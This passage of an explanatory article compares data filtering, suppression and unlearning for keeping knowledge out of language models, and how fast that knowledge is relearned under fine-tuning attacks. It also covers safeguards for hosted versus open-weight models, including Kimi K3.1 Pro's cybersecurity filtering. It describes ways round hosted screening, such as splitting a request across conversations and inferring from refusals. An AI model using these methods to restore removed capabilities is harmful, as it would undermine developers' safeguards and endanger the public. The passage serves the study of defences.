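DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone and 14 times as many as unlearning after training. Its advantage over filtering was threefold in the smallest models, which had 113 million parameters, and grew with model size.

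The barrier is still tiny in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. At the chip speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume, one H100 could process them in about 40 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for filtering alone.

The models also probably didn't relearn much medicine from so little text. The filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, which can cover only a small part of the subject. It probably learned mostly how medical papers are written, which is enough to make them easier to predict. The medical questions measure knowledge better. In a longer attack, the DETER models still did worse on these questions than the filtered models, but by the end they did about as well as the token-filtered models.

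The main side effect is that the model gets worse at biology. The damage was moderate at a billion parameters, as the table shows, but in the smallest models DETER harmed biology performance more than any of the other methods. Starting suppression later in training slowed relearning further but also reduced biology performance more. The approach also makes classifier errors more serious, because a harmless page can be both removed from the training data and used as a negative example.

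For a single relationship, the negative examples would be passages such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". Gradient ascent on whole passages might make the model worse at discussing Warsaw in general. Glarou and Jaggi suppressed only the medical tokens, which reduced the damage to biology but also made medicine easier to relearn. They didn't test anything as narrow as one fact. Their models were small, they pretrained each one only once, and they didn't count the extra compute for suppression when comparing how well the methods preserved useful knowledge.

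### Ignorance and slow learning

A model can lack knowledge without being slow to learn it. Two people who know no Polish would both fail a Polish exam today, but if one of them speaks Czech, that person would probably be able to pass it much sooner than the other.

For a model, ignorance is the gap on the target subject at release:

*G* = *L*(filtered) − *L*(unfiltered)

Here *L* is the loss on text about the subject. Slowness to learn is the training needed to close that gap, with the best attack available:

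*T* = min over all attacks of (training needed to bring *G* to 0)

A large *G* doesn't imply a large *T*. In the table above, the unlearned model did worse on medical questions than the DETER model, but it caught up using one fourteenth as much text. Glarou and Jaggi found an even clearer case when they varied how the optimizer, the program that updates the weights, tracked past updates. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record of those updates, the smallest model appeared far more ignorant of medicine, but nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

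Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. The absence of any information about the removed data in a model doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. Related knowledge from permitted text may remain, and how fast a model learns depends on more than what it knows at the start. Filtering can still slow an attack, but a developer who wants to guarantee slow relearning also has to show something about the attacks.

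Experiments in this field try only a few attacks, so each gives an upper limit on *T*, and a better attack might need less. The $79 for the protein model and the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* are limits of this kind. A developer can fairly report that a model resisted the attacks tested, but not that relearning must always take at least that long.

### Open weights and hosted models

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards at each point where missing knowledge might get in.

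| Route | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The developer can screen requests and answers | The user can switch screening off |
| Search tool | The developer can restrict what the tool returns | The user can connect any tool |
| Fine-tuning | The developer can forbid it or inspect the data | The user can train on any text |
| Later discoveries | The developer can update or withdraw the model | Existing copies stay as they are |

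Screening a hosted model is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers will have to keep blocking attempts to reintroduce removed knowledge, but whether a request is harmful can depend on text the developer never sees. For example, a contestant could ask about each half of the route through the old inn in a separate conversation. If the model refuses to discuss the inn, the contestant can also infer that the inn matters.

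Filtering is still useful for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past even good screening, and attackers can then extract less from a filtered model. The developer can also give trusted users the removed knowledge through a separate database or, if the model has removable modules, through a fuller version of it. With open weights, filtering may be the only safeguard that lasts, although it has the least support from other defences.

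Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent test of this position. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's pretraining text and from the practice tasks of a later training stage, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November 2026. According to The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the scores. Despite the filtering, the model also outperformed Moonshot's previous open model on this task.

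ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot admits the model can still identify security flaws but claims it is less able to do so than other advanced models. The company deliberately kept the model's general programming skill, and a capable programmer can find many flaws by reading code carefully. The scores don't show how much of the remaining 81% comes from such reasoning and how much from security text that the filter missed. They also measure the model before anyone outside the company has fine-tuned it or given it a security manual.

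Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data needed to retrain them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control access to the model. Restricting data could work for a subject that takes thousands of rare documents to teach, but it is much weaker for a single relationship, which a user can supply in one sentence. A relationship filter therefore protects best against people who don't know which fact is missing and can't easily find it.
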